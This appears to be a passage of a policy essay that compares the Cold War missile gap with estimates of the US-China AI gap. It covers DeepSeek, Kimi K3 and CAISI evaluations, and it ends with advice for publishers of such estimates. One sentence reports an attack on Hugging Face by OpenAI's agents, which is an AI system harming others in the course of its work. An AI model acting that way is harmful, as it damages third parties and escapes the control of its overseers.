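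Photographs settled the matter. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only parts of the Soviet Union. In August 1960 a Corona satellite returned its first film, which showed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies reported a "sharp downward revision" in a secret estimate, which the State Department has since published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

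| Source | Soviet ICBMs or launchers |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, 1957 | Hundreds of missiles as early as 1959 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 launchers in mid-1961 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Later figure for 1961 | 4 missiles |

The United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961, so the gap was in America's favour. Even the revised estimate was probably too high, although it allowed for launchers at the Soviet test range. According to a later estimate in the State Department's records, the Soviet Union had deployed only four launchers for its first type of ICBM outside that range.

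The correction did not stop the American build-up. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The new estimate gave the government a better basis for planning arms purchases in 1962 and 1963, but the United States had built more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. According to an unsigned account on Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen asked whether the planned numbers rested on an exaggerated estimate. Officials still settled on 1,200 at a meeting that November.

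It is hard to say how much of this the false estimate caused. The Air Force would have wanted more missiles anyway, and a president who had campaigned on the gap could not easily cancel them. Soviet growth is not clear evidence of a reaction either. American analysts estimated 205 to 235 Soviet launchers in mid-1964, but they had already concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred.

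Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly revealing its true strength. But doing so would have exposed its weakness during a crisis over Berlin. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, announced America's superiority in a public speech. Some historians think this humiliation helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year. If they are right, publishing an accurate estimate of the gap was also dangerous.

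### What the missile gap shows about AI

The missile gap is useful mainly as an example of how estimates go wrong. Analysts still compare one country's plans with forecasts for the other, as the wide range of estimates for Huawei's output shows. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, gave the highest estimate of the Soviet force, and companies that sell AI, chips or drones today have similar reasons to stress a rival's progress. A corrected estimate may come too late to change contracts a government has already signed for factories or data centres.

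Secrecy also makes the PLA's AI hard to count, but it matters much less for released models. Testers could assess Kimi K3 as soon as Moonshot sold access to it. In the 1950s, withholding an official estimate left the public with rumours and Soviet boasts, but if CAISI stopped publishing today, people would still have test scores from companies, bloggers and research institutes.

The missile gap also differed in that Americans thought they were behind when they were ahead, and better evidence largely ended that belief. The United States is already ahead in AI on current evidence. If Qian is right that many people fear a Chinese win anyway, a more accurate estimate of China's lag might calm them less than the satellite photographs did.

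The race models also fit AI better than missiles. They describe the danger of developing and using a technology carelessly, such as an accident or a loss of control, whereas the main danger of more ICBMs was nuclear war. One government ran the American missile program, while American AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another and would have reasons to hurry even if nobody measured China's AI power.

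### DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and the political use of results

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump said the model was a wake-up call for American industry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a Senate hearing that May at which a Republican and a Democrat both spoke of beating China. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the senators for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The paper argues that talk of an arms race has led politicians to give up regulation at home.

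DeepSeek is unlikely to have caused that talk, given the order of events. Five days before R1 came out, President Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead in AI. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on the day of R1's release, but he had promised to do so during the campaign. DeepSeek may have strengthened a view that was already common in both parties. The shock came from the model and its low reported cost, so we can learn little from it about the effect of publishing a measured gap.

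The effect of Kimi K3 is harder to judge. Its tie with OpenAI's best model on a popular ranking in July 2026 made the gap look narrow. American labs should then have become less willing to slow down if an apparently narrow gap always led to racing, but in September Amodei called for a slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several other American AI companies soon supported him, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter on developing tools for a slowdown. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a more obvious cause of this support for slowing down than Kimi K3. But it also happened in July, so we can't separate the two effects by timing.

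The clearest political use of an official evaluation was CAISI's September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model did better on almost every benchmark, and in software engineering and hacking it solved over 20% more tasks. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI put his statement near the top of its release, above the detailed findings.

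The findings support an American lead, but "dominates" overstates it. They also include a rise of nearly 1,000% in downloads of DeepSeek's models since January, which a politician could have used to raise alarm about China. Lutnick instead used the results to discourage people from adopting Chinese models and to credit Trump's AI plan, which had ordered CAISI to publish such evaluations. There is no sign that this made American labs develop models faster. The more likely harm was to CAISI's reputation, since foreign readers have less reason to trust a testing body whose results appear beside a minister's claim of victory.

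Causation can also run the other way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy and makes public debate about the risks harder. If so, countries that race hard will publish less, even if withholding information has no effect on how hard they race.

### Experiments on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants for a game with at least five rounds. In each round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

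The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players did not behave differently when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices. In a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people, players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. The odds were roughly 80 to 90% higher in the fullest versions of the analysis.

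The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, a lead did not reduce the odds and may have slightly raised them. So the experiment is better evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness than that a gap by itself makes them reckless.

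It also doesn't test the effect of publishing the gap, because the researchers did not compare players who knew the gap with players who didn't. Players in a short game are very different from officials, who have advisers, budgets and months to think.

Surveys leave a similar question unanswered. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measured support for regulating AI in seven countries and found it highest in China, Britain and the United States. Strong support in the two rival countries suggests that years of talk about a race have not turned their publics against regulation. The study's experiment varied the features of proposed rules, such as whether governments or firms would have authority, but not what people heard about the gap between countries.

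Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by telling one group that the gap between American and Chinese models is 3%, telling another that it is eight months and giving a third no figure, then asking how long a pause for safety each would support. Repeating the test with legislative staff would help, since they are closer to the decisions. The answers would still be opinions, which may not predict how a government behaves.

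### Whether to publish

The best argument for publishing an estimate of the gap is that less accurate estimates may otherwise go unchallenged. Without CAISI's test of V4, for example, readers would have had less to compare with DeepSeek's own much shorter estimate of the lag. Secrecy about a rival has also led to dangerous work that better information might have prevented. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. But they also note that the American project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was clear, so good information does not always stop a race.

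Agreements to slow down also need measures of the gap that both sides accept. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the follower gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, such a pact prevents a race only if the gap is within certain limits, so the parties must know its size. Publication also helps people who have no part in the race. The British and American institutes reported on Kimi K3's hacking skills four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for releasing the model's parameters, which gave defenders a little warning.

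The case against publishing is strongest when the gap is small. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models how states decide when to use a risky technology. In its model, a moderately hostile follower holds back unless it catches up with the leader, so a trusted report that it has caught up could lead it to use the technology. A detailed evaluation can also help the follower by showing which skills the leader has achieved and where the follower's own models fail. As Lutnick's statement shows, a publisher cannot control what politicians do with a careful result.

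For models already on sale or free to download, publishing evaluations seems clearly better than withholding them. The follower's developers can test those models themselves, so they would learn little from a public evaluation, while officials and journalists would otherwise have to rely on developers' claims. The decision is harder for models still inside the labs. Fudenberg and Koh's result favours disclosure if the two sides are trying to restrain each other, but if they are not, disclosing a near-tie may be dangerous, based on the other theoretical models. A reasonable compromise is to publish roughly how strong an unreleased model is and when its developer first had it, but not how the developer made it or which attacks it can carry out.

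### Choices for a publisher

*A published estimate should give a range and explain both ends.* The September 1961 estimate did this. Its lower figure of 10 was based on the assumption that the Soviet Union could fire from only a few launchers, at the test range and one other site. Its upper figure of 25 allowed for sites that the photographs had missed. The State Department's text includes the Air Force's dissent, and the analysts declined to give any number beyond mid-1963 because they had not yet reviewed the evidence for later years. Publishers of AI estimates should also attach probabilities. An official with six months of safety work to do can use the statement "There is a 70% chance that the lag is more than six months." If the estimate is only "three to nine months", readers can choose whichever end suits them.

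A published figure for the gap should appear next to its definition. For a model lag, the definition should include the date, the tests, which countries' models are compared and whether unreleased models count. For chips, it should include whether the figure counts them by where they are, who owns them or who can use them.

A release should report several measures together, because the narrowest gap alone would make the race look closer than it is, and the widest alone would make the lead look safer. CAISI's 2025 release did this, reporting performance, cost, security and adoption side by side. The measures should stay the same from one edition to the next, because a publisher who chooses new ones each time can always find one that supports the current story.

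The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is a useful example of sharing the work with another evaluator. UK AISI and CAISI labelled it preliminary, included error bars and stated the limits of their tests. But Britain is an ally of the United States, so Chinese readers have little reason to treat it as neutral. An institute in a third country could test both countries' released models on the same private tasks, although it would need the developers' help to test unreleased ones.

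American and Chinese evaluators could also agree on methods without sharing models. In a Cold War precedent, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear tests at each other's sites in 1988 to settle a dispute about how to estimate the size of an explosion. Two years later both countries ratified a treaty limiting such tests. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns, however, that joint work on AI can advance a rival's capabilities or expose sensitive information. For example, estimating the danger AI hacking poses to a country's infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure. Agreeing on how to score mathematics or safety tests would be a less risky start.

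*A headline should claim only what the evidence supports.* Words such as "dominates" and "closes the gap" can lead readers to treat one test as the score of a single race. Späth argues that the idea of a single race misleads most governments into pursuing frontier models they cannot build instead of managing their dependence on other countries' AI. The table shows three claims rewritten using results already described.

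| Claim | Problem | Plainer version |
|---|---|---|
| American AI "dominates" | Gives no size and covers every kind of AI | The best DeepSeek model tested trailed the best American one on almost every benchmark |
| China has nearly closed the performance gap | Relies on a percentage of a scale with no true zero | Voters preferred the best American model about 56% of the time |
| The gap is just 3% | Hides the difference in errors | DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more points than Anthropic's on one test |

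*The release should not include officials' comments.* A 1985 directive on American economic statistics told government officials to wait an hour after publication before commenting on the figures. A similar rule for AI evaluations would give journalists the numbers before ministers could comment, though ministers could still claim victory afterwards.
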